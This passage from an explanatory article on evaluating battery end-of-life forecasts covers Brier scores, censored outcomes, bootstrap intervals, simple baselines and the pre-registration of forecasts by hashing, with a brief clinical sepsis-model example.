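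An operator can use a cutoff of 100 cycles, three weeks, or 15% of the manufacturer's warranted life. The operator can also use a stopping time, such as the first cycle at which capacity falls to 98%, which is cycle 200 for all three two-slope batteries.

### What to report

A single score for all cutoffs hides differences between them. The table below gives results from *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection*, which forecast the probability that each of 42 held-out batteries would fail by a given cycle. No battery had failed before the last cutoff, so all 42 were at risk at every cutoff.

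The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The constant forecast gives every battery the same probability, the share that failed, so its score can be calculated from the number of batteries and the number of failures.

| Failure by cycle | Failed | Survived | Unknown | Constant forecast | Forecast at cycle 150 | Forecast at cycle 200 | Forecast at cycle 300 |
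|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | 28 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| 800 | 20 | 19 | 3 | 0.250 | 0.074 | 0.084 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 10 | 9 | 0.211 | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.082 |

The forecasts are much better than the constant, even though the constant uses the true share of failures. They are also clearly better for cycle 500 than for cycle 1,000.

The study left the batteries in the unknown column out of its scores. Among the 33 batteries with a known outcome at cycle 1,000, 70% had failed. The failure rate for the whole group would be 55% if the other nine all survived and 76% if they all failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is between 56% and 61%, depending on when the nine records stopped. Leaving batteries out raises the apparent failure rate because a battery that fails at cycle 400 always counts, while a healthy one whose test stops at cycle 900 does not.

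One remedy is to give more weight to batteries with known outcomes that resemble those with missing outcomes. In the study's simulations, when whether an outcome was missing depended on measured features, leaving out those cases made the Brier score look 0.0081 better than it was. Weighting reduced this bias to 0.0001. When it depended directly on the unknown lifetime, weighting only reduced the bias from 0.0252 to 0.0206.

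Every score should appear with the number of units at risk, since the group changes as batteries fail. RMSE for the two-slope batteries rose from 147 cycles at cutoff 500 to 180 at cutoff 600 because the battery that was easy to forecast had reached end of life and left the test. For the two batteries at risk at both cutoffs, RMSE was 180 each time, so it helps to report the error for a fixed group as well.

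Uncertainty should reflect the number of batteries, not rows or forecasts. A common method is to repeatedly draw whole batteries at random with replacement and recalculate the score each time. For forecasts at cycle 200 of failure by cycle 500, this gave an average Brier score of 0.060 and a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.107. With intervals this wide, the rise from 0.074 to 0.084 in the middle row of the table is probably noise. The nine scores are also not independent, because they come from the same 42 batteries.

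Treating related rows as independent can make a confidence interval far too narrow. When *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* accounted for lines in the same project being related, its confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and nine of 15 effects were no longer statistically significant. The spread of scores across cross-validation folds is not a substitute for such an interval because the folds share much of their training data, as Baygin and colleagues point out.

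Finally, the report needs a simple baseline. Gogas simulated *random walks*, series whose next change is unpredictable, so no model can beat repeating the last value. Picking the best of ten models on the test set produced a false success in 32% of the simulated datasets, and R² was high in more than 90%. Choosing the model on the training data and testing it once against a simple benchmark cut false successes to 0–1%, although this stricter rule also misses some real skill. A high R² is just as easy to get when predicting a battery's capacity in the next cycle. For a two-slope battery, repeating the last reading is never wrong by more than 0.001.

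### Register forecasts before the outcomes exist

Even a careful replay uses a file that contains the outcomes, and a researcher can rerun the replay until the score looks good. In a *prospective test*, the researcher records the forecasts before the outcomes exist, so no input can contain those outcomes and no language model can have memorised them.

Ahmed recommends hashing and timestamping the forecasts before the results come out. A *hash* is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A laboratory can publish the hash, keep the forecasts private, and later prove that it has not altered them.

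The laboratory should also register the scoring rule. In the battery example, 60 batteries are still running on 1 January 2026, and 30 fail during the year. On 1 January 2027 the laboratory can score a forecast of "failure during 2026" for all 60. It can score forecasts of the exact lifetime for only the 30 that failed, all of which had fewer than 200 cycles left when it made the forecasts. If it chose between these scores afterwards, it could pick the more flattering one.

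In Wong and colleagues' large 2026 test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the software scored patients during their stay, before anyone knew who would develop sepsis. Researchers still need to choose how to summarise live scores and record that choice before the results arrive, because this model's AUC is much higher with each patient's highest score than with every score. Hiding the forecasts from doctors, as Dutta and colleagues did, keeps the alerts from changing the outcome, but it also means no patient benefits from a correct warning during the test.
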